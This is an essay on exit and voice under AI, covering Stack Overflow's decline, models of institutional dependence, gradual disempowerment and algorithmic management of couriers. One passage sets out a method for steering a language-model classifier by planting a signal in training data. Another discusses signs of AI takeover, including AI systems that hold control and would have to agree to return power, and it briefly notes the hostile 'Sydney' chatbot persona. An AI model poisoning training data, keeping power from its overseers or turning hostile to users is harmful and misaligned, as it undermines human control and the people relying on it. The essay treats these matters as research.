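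Protesters in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September 1989, according to the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, and more than 300,000 marched on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later. Some demonstrators had chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here", and in early September a Berlin newspaper described the two groups marching separately. Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could also be heard as a threat, meaning "You won't get rid of us".

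Hirschman thought that people who had won the freedom to leave began to behave as adults with a right to speak. The flight of so many citizens also showed those who remained that the state was losing control. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, likewise argues that mass departure gave protesters a common focus. This is a single case, and the regime also fell for other reasons, including the Soviet Union's decision not to send troops. The mechanism also depended on everyone knowing that thousands of people were crossing the border, whereas an accountant who stops ringing a helpline does so unnoticed.

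Better statistical evidence comes from drivers for the American ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. Carlson, Yeaton and Meier collected 681,669 posts for *(Partial) Exit and Voice in the Labor Market*. The posts were written by 15,489 drivers in 59 US metropolitan areas between January 2014 and January 2018, on the largest online drivers' forum. Uber was the dominant company, and Lyft gained on it faster in some cities than in others. A driver can work for both and shift hours between them from day to day, which Carlson and colleagues call partial exit.

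When Lyft's market share in a city rose, drivers there wrote more about Lyft the following month, including about signing up. They also wrote more in the forum's advocacy section, where drivers discuss strikes, lawsuits and whether they should count as employees. Posting clearly increased in only these two of the forum's twelve main sections. The effect on advocacy was small. Even a large rise in Lyft's share, of 30 percentage points, led to only about one more advocacy post a month for every nine drivers on the forum. Within that section, the increase in talk about employee status was fairly clear, while the increase in talk about strikes and unions could more easily be due to chance.

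Carlson and colleagues attribute the result to fear of retaliation. Uber could cut off a driver's access to the app without giving a reason, and some drivers believed it had done so to people who criticised it. Losing access does much more harm to a driver with no alternative than to one who can drive for Lyft. Posts containing the words "fired" or "deactivated" became about a quarter less common when Lyft gained 20 points. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show whether Uber removed fewer drivers or drivers worried less.

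A small calculation shows why the same alternative can make one person louder and another quieter. Say that someone speaks up if

*v* > *c* + *pL*,

where *v* is what she expects to gain by speaking, *c* is the trouble it takes, *p* is the chance of retaliation and *L* is what retaliation would cost her. A better alternative reduces *L*, because she has somewhere to go. It also reduces *v*, because she has less riding on the outcome.

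Suppose that for one driver *v* is $30, *c* is $5, *p* is 5% and *L* is $600. Speaking has an expected cost of $35, so she keeps quiet. Then Lyft grows, and she moves half her hours to it. Her gain from a better deal at Uber falls to $15, but losing access to Uber would now cost her only $150, so the expected cost of speaking falls to $12.50 and she speaks. An airline passenger faces no retaliation. If complaining is worth $8 to him and takes $5 of effort, he complains. If a rival airline opens a route and he moves half his flights to it, complaining is worth only $4 and he doesn't bother. These invented numbers illustrate Carlson and colleagues' condition that exit tends to strengthen voice where speaking is dangerous and to replace it where speaking is safe.

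The condition reconciles the findings on drivers and airline passengers, and also fits East Germany, where the risk was prison or worse. It is still a theory that Carlson and colleagues devised partly to explain earlier mixed findings, and their forum data cover only one industry. Their controls account for anything that affected all cities equally in a given month, but not for a local quarrel with Uber, which could have both sent passengers to Lyft and made drivers angrier. Most importantly, they measured only what drivers said on the forum. Discussing a strike is a step towards one, but the study does not show whether the drivers went on to strike. These drivers also still worked for Uber at least some of the time, so they had a reason to care how it treated them.

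For AI, the condition suggests that the effect on voice depends on what people risk by speaking. A parent who worries that a teacher will take a complaint out on her child may be more willing to complain once an AI tutor can fill the gaps. On a public website where anyone can complain under a pseudonym, people have little retaliation to fear, so an easy alternative should mostly reduce voice.

### The decline of question-and-answer sites

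Stack Overflow, launched in 2008, is the obvious place to test this. Programmers post questions there, other programmers answer them in public, and readers vote on the answers. Users asked more than 100,000 questions in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, according to counts from the site's public database.

Chatbots caused only part of the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. The site received about 200,000 questions a month at its peak in the mid-2010s, and the monthly number had fallen by about half before ChatGPT was released. By then, many common questions already had answers, and newcomers had long complained that moderators were rude and quick to close their questions. The company admitted in 2018 that the site was not very welcoming.

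In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions it answered badly at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The researchers consider this a low estimate, since some people on the comparison sites were presumably using ChatGPT too. There is no similar comparison for the much larger fall since then, but better chatbots and coding agents are probably the main reason.

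Studies disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, and no significant change in how readers rated the posts, so the site was losing more than beginners' questions. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that newer users accounted for most of the decline up to March 2023. The disagreement matters in Granovetter's model because a site that loses occasional visitors may keep everyone who would start a protest, while one that loses its regulars may not. Burtch and colleagues also found no decline in programmers' communities on the discussion site Reddit over the same period, and suggest that social ties kept people there, which Hirschman would have called loyalty.

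Most of the decline probably doesn't mean that programmers have lost their voice. Someone who asks how to sort a list wants help and isn't trying to change anything, so her question was never voice in Hirschman's sense. If a chatbot answers it in seconds without scolding her, she is better off, and the drop of more than 96% in questions may largely reflect people getting what they wanted. The programmers who cared most about the site also kept speaking up as visitors left. In June 2023, volunteer moderators went on strike over a company policy that restricted when they could remove answers they suspected AI had written. They went back to work in August after negotiating new terms.

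Programmers who are satisfied with chatbots can still leave Stack Overflow worse than it was. When an answer there is wrong, a stranger can vote it down, explain the mistake or post a better answer, and the next reader benefits. A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen. That person may catch the error or report it to the company, but other programmers can't dispute an answer they never see. The group can therefore lose its ability to contest what its members rely on, even if every member is pleased with the service. How much this matters depends on how often the answers are wrong, and chatbots have become far more accurate at programming since 2022.

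The garment workers' phone line suggests another defence of a quiet forum, which is that people may value having it there for the rare question a chatbot can't answer. But the phone line worked whether or not anyone had used it that week, because the employer was at the other end, while a forum depends on experts who drop by to see what is new. If they find little worth answering, some stop coming, and the next person with a hard question waits longer and is more likely to try a chatbot. This resembles what Granovetter called a reverse bandwagon, in which some people's departure leads others to stop taking part.

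Neither study of the decline measured how users govern the site, such as whether they still turn out to contest a rule they dislike, so neither shows that voice has declined as well. But fewer questions could plausibly lead to less voice because of the site's rules. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their questions and answers, and they need a minimum number of points to vote in moderator elections. A newcomer who takes all her questions to a chatbot never earns those points, so she can't vote in the elections.

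## Why an organisation listens, and when it can stop

When Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators went on strike in 2023, the company had a practical reason to negotiate, since they cleaned up the site for free. They had more leverage than a visitor who disliked the same policy, because they could withdraw work the company needed. AI could take over the work that gives people this leverage, and an organisation that no longer needs them can ignore their complaints.

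### Exit, voice and dependence as a game

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's theory into a game between a citizen and a government. The government has already taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for instance by raising a tax. She can leave, complain or put up with it. Leaving is worth *E* to her and includes any change in behaviour that withdraws her support, such as moving her savings or voting for another party. Putting up with the loss is worth 0. (Clark and colleagues call this loyalty, though it involves none of the attachment Hirschman had in mind.) Complaining lowers her payoff by *c*. Her continued support is worth *L* to the government. If she complains, the government can return what it took, and she stays. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

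The game is easiest to solve from the end. A citizen who gets no answer leaves if *E* is greater than 0. The government knows this, so it compares *L*, which it gets by giving way and keeping her, with 1, which it gets by keeping the benefit and losing her. If *E* is zero or less, she will stay whatever happens, and the government can ignore her and have both. The citizen, for her part, only bothers to complain if success would leave her at least as well off as leaving straight away. A complaint therefore succeeds only if

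*E* > 0, *L* > 1 and *E* ≤ 1 − *c*.

Suppose leaving is worth 0.4 to her and complaining costs 0.2.

| | Government needs her (*L* = 1.5) | Government can do without her (*L* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Government gets by giving way** | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| **Government gets by ignoring her** | 1 | 1 |
| **Its choice** | gives way | ignores her |
| **Citizen gets by complaining** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Citizen gets by leaving at once** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

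When *L* is 1.5, the citizen complains and gets the benefit back. When it is 0.7, the government ignores complaints, so a citizen who foresees this leaves without complaining. A citizen who overestimates her importance complains before leaving, which makes her 0.2 worse off than if she had just left.

Being able to leave is necessary for a person to have power here, but it is not sufficient. Hirschman's groundnut shippers could stop using the railway, but its managers could do without their business.

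A very good alternative can also prevent a complaint that would have worked. If an AI tutor raises the value of giving up on a school's mathematics lessons from 0.4 to 0.9, and complaining would bring a parent at most 0.8, she will buy the tutor even if the school needs her and would have given way. Clark and colleagues explain in the same way why wealthy parents choose private schools when they could have forced the public ones to improve. So AI can weaken voice by making *E* too large, as well as by making *L* too small.

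A longer version of the game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* lets the government decide whether to take the benefit in the first place. The government does not take it from anyone it needs who could leave, because it would have to give the benefit back. The most powerful citizens therefore rarely complain, and neither do the most helpless, who know that complaining would be useless. If *L* then falls from 1.5 to 0.7 for a powerful citizen, the government gains by taking her benefit. Counting complaints beforehand would have given no warning, because she had never needed to complain.

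Silence can also hide how much a government depends on its citizens. According to Clark and colleagues, most observers thought East Germany's government was fairly independent of its citizens until the opening of the Hungarian border in 1989 gave people a way out and showed that the government had needed them all along.

The game treats the citizens as one person, or as a group that already acts together, so it leaves out Olson's free-riding problem. It also makes no assumption about who deserves to win. The benefit at stake could be a civil right or a subsidy that a lobby should never have had.

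### What firms, cultures and states need from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could make nearly everybody less necessary at about the same time. Their argument amounts to a forecast that *L* will fall, though they don't use the game. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

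As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human work, institutions lose a reason to look after people. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked and nobody tried to seize power. A firm that had people check each decision would lose business to firms that didn't, and a government might fear falling behind its rivals.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, for over a century about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms therefore need people both as workers and as customers, and people can mostly afford to buy things because they work. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force, and so would boycotts once people had less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or state payments but have less and less say over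 what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is still growing.

Culture depends on people because ideas and customs have needed human minds to carry them. A belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with that community, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to material could remove that limit by keeping an idea in circulation whether or not it is good for anyone. An early and fairly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, the press reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This part of the argument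 has the least to do with leverage, because nobody is in charge of a culture as a minister is in charge of a tax, and so nobody could give way to a complaint.

States have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive to their people. Even a dictator depends on police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and on officials, who use their own judgement when they apply a rule. AI could replace some people in all three groups, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.

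Oil states provide the main evidence that the source of a government's money affects whom it listens to. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and political scientists have found that such revenue tends to go with authoritarian rule. Clark and colleagues argue that the share of a government's income that comes from oil matters, not the amount of oil it has, because the share determines whether it can do without its citizens' taxes.

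*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI soon, before they lose any incentive to help their citizens. It describes most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for those two countries. Their governments have used oil money to keep taxes low and pay for public services. The comparison is better evidence that people can lose their say while remaining comfortable. It also raises a problem for the proposal, because a government funded by an AI tax is in much the same position as one funded by oil.

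Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about redistribution in general. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now get their income from a state that depends less on them. Such a payment could be well worth having, but it would solve the problem of income without restoring people's leverage. It could even reduce their leverage further, because people who live on a payment from the state risk more by opposing it.

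### Counting who can decide

An organisation may listen to people less because it needs them less, or because fewer people take part in its decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research institute, propose a way to measure the change in who takes part. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a question whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

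A board of five decides by majority vote (this example is invented and is not RAND's). Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten possible groups of three, or minimal majorities. The table shows what happens to these majorities as AI systems take over seats.

| AI members | All-human majorities | Mixed majorities | All-AI majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
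| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without an AI's vote only if all three of them agree. With three AI members, they always need an AI's vote. The first replacement causes the largest loss, removing six of the ten possible all-human majorities, at a stage when a board might think it was running a small trial.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can erode people's part in decisions. An organisation can remove people from a decision, give AI systems a part in it, or let AI shape which options people can consider. Each replacement on the board combines the first two. The third, which they call agenda control, would not appear in the table. Suppose the board's five members are all human and must appoint a director from 40 applicants, and software gives them a shortlist of three. All ten majorities are still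 human, but if four of the members would have preferred an applicant the software left out, they may never find out.

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that can decide everything. That also describes a five-member board that must be unanimous, where the only decisive coalition is all five members, so we also need to know who is in the coalition. Counting seats is misleading too if an AI member votes as the chair has instructed, because the chair then has an extra vote and the AI has no independent influence. Even an all-human board can ignore its staff. The model describes who makes a decision, whereas the game of Clark and colleagues examines whether the decision-makers have any reason to listen to everyone else.

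In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives some simpler signs to watch, including how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The trend matters more to him than any one figure. Even so, a falling rate of overrides may only mean that the recommendations have improved. He also gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the process: AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from many connected decisions would be expensive. The last two could apply long before any AI system controlled anything. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could still return decisions to people, and that governments consider requiring a minimum human share in areas such as military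 decisions. They offer a way to measure erosion but do not estimate how much has happened.

### Protest and backlash

People might fight back well before they lose their leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment hardly allow for this. He argues that in these accounts feedback always makes matters worse, and society drifts towards disaster with very little organised opposition. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the riots against threshing machines two decades later. More recently, American screenwriters used a strike to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may organise better than earlier ones did.

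Jedlička also doubts that events would take the same course everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over companies and public debate. This counts against the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that disempowerment would be global. He adds that people can react to a technology before it arrives. Fear of very powerful AI could lead to restrictions that change its development, a break in social life that he calls the "social singularity".

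Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They think companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI surveillance and policing could make protest much less effective.

Clark and colleagues assume that a complaint has already done its damage by the time the government responds, so the damage doesn't affect its choice. But a strike or a blockade can continue until the government gives way. Suppose we add this to their game, so that holding out lowers the government's payoff by *d*. If *L* is greater than 1 − *d*, the government now gives way to a citizen who could leave. For example, when *L* is 0.7 and a protest lowers its payoff by 0.4, giving way is worth 0.7 and holding out only 0.6. If *d* is greater than 1, the government also gives way to people who can't leave. On this reading,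 the disagreement is about *d*, which Jedlička expects to be high and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to bring down.

Protesters probably have a better chance while employers and governments still need them. The screenwriters could stop production because the studios needed scripts, and a similar strike would achieve less if the studios had an acceptable substitute. Partial automation may even increase workers' leverage for a time. In a simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI still can't do some of the work, then collapse before automation is complete. While their pay is rising, workers might bargain hard, or they might feel no need to.

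Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a government that puts down an uprising can come out stronger. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. His criticism makes a smooth and uncontested decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the people who resist would win.

### Institutions that already ignore many people

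Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument from the claim that economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want. They say in a footnote that they don't mean these systems are just, or that they satisfy people in every instance. Even this modest claim is open to doubt. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with what Americans said they wanted. They found that the average citizen's wishes made almost no difference once they accounted for those of affluent people and organised interest groups. Other researchers have replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get their way regardless.

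If institutions already pay little attention to many people, those people have less to lose from AI. But the game also predicts this unequal treatment, because a government has reason to respond only to people it needs who could go elsewhere. Clark and colleagues give the example of Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments looked after industries that relied on advanced technology and skilled people, and preyed on the general population. AI might move more people into the position that most Mexicans were in. This would be a serious loss for a skilled worker whose employer has always had to take her seriously, and a much smaller one for somebody who never had leverage.

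Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept much of the doubt and still be right about the direction of change. But without a measured starting point, they can't say how much people stand to lose, and they acknowledge that many of these systems have no external standard to measure against.

### What voters, owners and consumers could still do

Citizens who were no longer needed as workers would still have the vote, but Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that voting can continue after it has stopped mattering. He describes governments that turn to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive, and that lose a little of their own competence each time, until elected representatives only approve what a system recommends. In his simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to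 35 years with common safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the assumptions he built into the simulation, not from data, so they are very weak evidence that votes will lose their meaning.

Oil provides some evidence, and it is more encouraging. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States all became major oil producers and remained democracies. Clark and colleagues explain that elections and parliaments were well established there before the money arrived, so voters could supervise how governments spent it. Oil revenue seems to do more to prevent new democracies than to destroy existing ones. If AI revenue works the same way, established democracies have a considerable advantage.

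Norwegians may still have more to fear from AI than they did from oil. Oil replaced part of the tax revenue the state needed from its citizens, but the government still needed them to teach, nurse, pay income tax and serve in the army. AI might replace several of these contributions together. A legal right can give people power that doesn't depend on being useful, as when an employer must obtain a works council's consent. But such rights last only as long as somebody enforces them, and they will be easier to weaken once the people they protect can no longer strike.

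Ownership is another possible source of power. If households owned the companies that run AI, they would receive the profits, and as shareholders they could vote on how the companies behave. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital could keep people wealthy, but expect them to take less and less part in economic decisions. Owners may delegate their decisions because AI decides better. They can take those decisions back if they keep the ability to do so. Shareholders also usually vote in proportion to what they own, so a person with a few shares in her pension fund has a small income from AI and practically no influence over it. Wider ownership would help to spread that influence more evenly, but would not stop owners from delegating their decisions.

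Finally, consumers have leverage over anyone who wants their money, whether or not they have jobs. A retired person can change supermarkets as easily as an employed one. This leverage would last as long as people had money to spend and firms made most of their profit by selling to them. It would shrink if AI-run firms came to trade mainly with each other. If people's money came from the state, their leverage as consumers would depend on their leverage as voters.

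### Leverage from the data people supply

AI developers also depend on the public, because many systems learn from data their users produce. A platform that has replaced its recruiters with software still needs people's résumés to train that software. One person who withholds or changes her data does not affect a large system, but a coordinated group can.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group has to be. Suppose a freelancing platform trains a program, called a classifier, to tag each résumé with the person's skills. A group wants the classifier to give a certain tag to any résumé that contains a signal, such as an unusual character that employers won't notice. Each member puts the signal in her résumé and makes sure that the résumé has that tag in the training data. The classifier then learns to associate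 the signal with the tag.

The group succeeds to the extent that the classifier gives the desired tag to résumés with the signal added. For a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data, the success rate *S* is at least

1 − *Δξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*,

where *α* is the group's share of everyone in the data and *ξ* is the largest share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal. *Δ* is at most 1, and measures how much more strongly the signal pointed to some other tag before the group acted. Rearranging this gives a group size that is large enough to reach any target *S*:

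*α* = *Δξ*/(1 − *S* + *Δξ*).

In the least favourable case, where *Δ* is 1, about 1% of people are enough to reach a target of 90% if one ordinary résumé in a thousand contains the signal. If only one in ten thousand does, about 0.1% are enough. On a platform with 30,000 résumés, that means roughly 300 people at the first rate and 30 at the second. The groups can be this small because few other résumés contain the signal. At the first rate, the group's 300 examples compete with only about 30 others.

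Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with ten computing skills. A group that could change both the text and the tags succeeded almost completely by altering fewer than 100 résumés, while a group that could change only the text needed to alter a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to steer because they learned the pattern more reliably. The theory also covers groups that want a classifier to ignore something, such as private information about them.

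Free riding is also less of a problem in small groups. A secret signal reduces it because only people who know the signal benefit. A group that wants a platform to ignore everyone's private information cannot limit the benefit to its members in this way.

Hardt and colleagues assumed a single group whose members all follow the plan, and later work has relaxed this. *Sync or Sink* (2025) allows for imperfect coordination and for several groups, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) examines two groups acting on the same system, possibly with different aims. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), success depends on how large the groups are and how well their goals agree. Models with several groups are closer to real campaigns, in which people who share a broad aim often belong to separate organisations with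 different tactics.

The platform might also respond by deleting the strange character or getting its training data elsewhere. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers platforms that use differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. A platform could adopt it to protect its users, and it would also weaken the efforts of a small group. It is also uncertain whether AI developers will keep needing people's data. Model collapse suggests that they will want at least some human-made material, but they may need less of it from any particular group.

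Steering a classifier also gives a group only limited power, because it changes the system's output without changing who makes the rules. The freelancers in the example might get more job offers, some perhaps for skills they don't have, while the platform kept setting its commission. To negotiate over the commission, they would have to tell the platform who they were and what they wanted, and offer in return to stop altering or withholding their data. Identifying themselves would make their signal easier to find. Hardt and colleagues did not study this kind of bargaining.

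## Workers managed by algorithm

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to discipline workers, either fully or in part. Freelancers who sign up with a platform adopt it voluntarily, but most employees who get their tasks or shifts from software did not choose it, because their employer bought the software.

Platform workers are therefore the better test of whether people who join freely can end up without a say in the rules they work under. Their choice is still limited, because a courier who accepts a platform's terms in March has not agreed to the lower fees it introduces in June, and he may have joined because nobody else would hire him. Employees can show what happens when an organisation delegates decisions about its members, since the employer adopts the software voluntarily but may coerce staff into working with it.

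Each person who joins a platform also affects those already on it. Suppose 40 couriers share 400 orders on a Friday evening, ten each. If ten more people sign up and the number of orders stays the same, each courier gets eight, a fifth fewer than before. For this reason, couriers in a British city demanded in 2019 that a delivery company stop recruiting.

### From the first order to a closed account

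Two interview studies give a good idea of what a student who starts delivering food by bicycle might face. Kougiannou and Mendonça interviewed British couriers for *Breaking the Managerial Silencing of Worker Voice in Platform Capitalism* (2021), and Erbil and Özbilgin interviewed couriers, drivers and online freelancers in Turkey for *Silenced by design*.

The app offers the student an order, and she can accept it or turn it down. She doesn't know why she got it instead of the courier beside her. Couriers in the British city generally did not know how the companies assigned orders. The student can ring a support line about a delivery in progress, but for anything else she has to fill in a form in the app. Most of the British couriers said the companies sent a generic answer to these forms and rarely followed up. One asked for a new delivery bag in June and gave up after four months and three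 reminders. Couriers wait outside the same restaurants, so the student can still ask the others whether they are getting fewer orders too.

A freelancer on an online marketplace such as Upwork can't do that, because the people competing with her may live on another continent. She also has trouble finding out why clients stop inviting her to apply for projects. The cause could be weak demand, a change in her profile or something the platform did, but she may see only that her calendar is empty (Wang, 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*).

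Next, the student's performance score falls. Arda, a 22-year-old courier in Turkey, told Erbil and Özbilgin that this happened to him although he had delivered everything on time. The app gave no reason, he got fewer shifts, and he could find nobody to call and no office to visit. Another courier tried to answer a customer who he said had falsely accused him of rudeness, and received only an automated warning. Co-workers are less help here than with assignment, because each has a separate score and a low one may look deserved. A 19-year-old courier whose weekly income dropped by 20% for the same hours assumed he must have been inefficient. People who blame themselves are unlikely to complain, even if the system is at fault.

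Pay is different because a cut affects many couriers at once, and they can't all blame it on their own mistakes. The British couriers began to organise when one company suddenly reduced its fees. Frequent changes make a cut harder to spot. Volkan, who had worked for platforms in Turkey for seven years, described a fee per delivery, then a bonus for distance, then a system of "quests" that changed every week. Couriers who compare earnings under rules like these may not be able to tell whether the company is paying less or they have had a bad week.

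Finally, the student gets a message saying that the company has closed her account. Kougiannou and Mendonça quote a message in which the company accused a courier of fraud over orders incorrectly marked as delivered, and ended the agreement immediately. They report that couriers had no chance to ask for an explanation or defend themselves. The student's friends can still reach her in their chat group, but they can't restore her account, and they may become more cautious themselves. Pars, a driver in Turkey, lost access for two days because of unexplained "suspicious activity". He said he would never dare to question a low fee now, because his family depends on the job. Uber drivers on the American forum discussed earlier had similar fears.

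Some platforms warn workers about poor performance before penalizing them. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 countries. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), 20% to 27% of them, depending on the group, worked through platforms that immediately suspend or dismiss people for poor performance. More than 40% would get a warning, and about a third faced no such penalties. Wang notes that the researchers used a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach, so the percentages may not hold for platform workers in general.

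### How common these systems are

Algorithmic management has spread well beyond platforms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* counts a firm as an adopter if it provides at least one of 15 kinds of tool, from software that draws up work schedules to software that penalises poor performance.

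| Country | Any tool | Tools that instruct | Tools that monitor | Tools that evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| **France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average)** | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| **Japan** | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools.

Employees report much lower figures. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey, 19% of employees in the EU said that a computer program monitored their performance, 18% that one allocated their tasks, and 10% that one determined their working hours. The two surveys measure different things. A large firm counts fully in the OECD's figures even if it uses software only to record working hours in one department, and that software need not involve AI. Eurofound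 counted only employees who said that a program managed them in one of these three ways, and some employees may not know that a program manages them.

Smaller firms use these systems too. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) cite an October 2026 Eurobarometer poll in which 42% of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies in the EU said they used AI or algorithmic management. Nearly half of the employers polled distrusted AI for staffing decisions, so distrust does not seem to have prevented widespread use.

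Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management reported more job strain, which it defines as job demands exceeding the resources a person has to meet them. The link was strongest for scheduling and performance monitoring. People in strained jobs were more exhausted and had more conflict between work and family if a program also monitored their performance. Automated task allocation did not add to these problems, and automated scheduling may have eased them slightly. These associations may not be causal, because employers may install monitoring software where work is already intense. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found the harmful associations almost only in central and eastern EU countries. It credits labour market institutions with protecting workers in the west, although the two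 regions also differ in wages and the kinds of work people do.

Strain doesn't measure voice, but the OECD also asked managers about problems that bear on it. Of those using the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, the most common concern, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions. An employee in such a firm can still go to her manager, which Arda could not do, but the manager may be unable to explain the decision or say who could change it.

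Managers said that almost two-thirds of the firms consulted workers or their representatives about these tools. Workers may see such consultation differently. FEPS, a Brussels think tank close to Europe's social democrats, reports that in a survey in Finland, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms. The OECD did not cover Finland.

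### Couriers who organised in a British city

The British case is useful because the couriers once had somebody to talk to. When the delivery companies first arrived in the city, they had local offices and appointed experienced couriers as "Courier Leads", who trained newcomers and heard complaints. This gave couriers little influence, but it was more than they had later, when the companies replaced the leads with automated emails and then online forms. Software made it easier to do without the leads, but couriers and managers said the companies removed them mainly to satisfy the legal rules on treating couriers as independent contractors.

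One manager told Kougiannou and Mendonça that the company did not want couriers to depend on the job, and that new couriers caused less trouble than long-serving ones. He conceded that experienced couriers knew the shortcuts, but said that newcomers learned quickly and the algorithm already suggested the fastest route. Software had made the couriers' experience less valuable to the company, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear on a much larger scale.

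The couriers still had some leverage, because customers won't wait days for a meal. In February 2019 they formed a network, and in April they sent one company a list of demands with notice of a two-hour strike on a Saturday evening in May. They wanted pay for time spent waiting at restaurants, evidence and a fair procedure before the company closed anyone's account, and a freeze on recruitment. Shortly before the strike, the company agreed to the freeze, offered to meet them and invited them to test new features of the app. By June, couriers were also getting better fees.

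The network also sought support from outside the companies. It asked restaurants to switch off their apps during strikes, which left strike-breakers without orders. Couriers delivered free meals to homeless people to win over the public, and discussed cycle lanes with the city council.

But the couriers had won concessions without gaining any control over the software. After the summer, one of the companies began giving delivery orders to couriers with mopeds and cars ahead of those with bicycles, which most of the couriers in the study rode. In response, they went on strike every Saturday from September to November. They could contest a rule and sometimes get it changed, but they had no agreement that stopped a company from introducing another one.

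Kougiannou and Mendonça interviewed 29 couriers and two managers, observed nine meetings and read the network's private chats between February and October 2019. They learned in detail how couriers organised, but they chose interviewees who knew the network well and learned little about couriers who never joined. They also publicised the campaign on Twitter, so they were not neutral observers. A study of one city can't show how often such networks succeed, or whether couriers under human managers would have won more.

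### Finding colleagues and reaching the company

Platform workers in many other places have built their own channels. Dasgupta, McDonnell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 articles in *A systematic review on worker voice in the platform economy* and found that platform workers use their voice for four purposes: helping one another, organising, making their work visible to the public and confronting companies in court. Drivers meet at petrol stations and airport car parks, and keep in touch through chat groups. In Indonesia, communities of drivers appoint people to help colleagues who have an accident or break down. Some groups later challenge the companies. A member of an Italian riders' union said it had begun as a group of friends.

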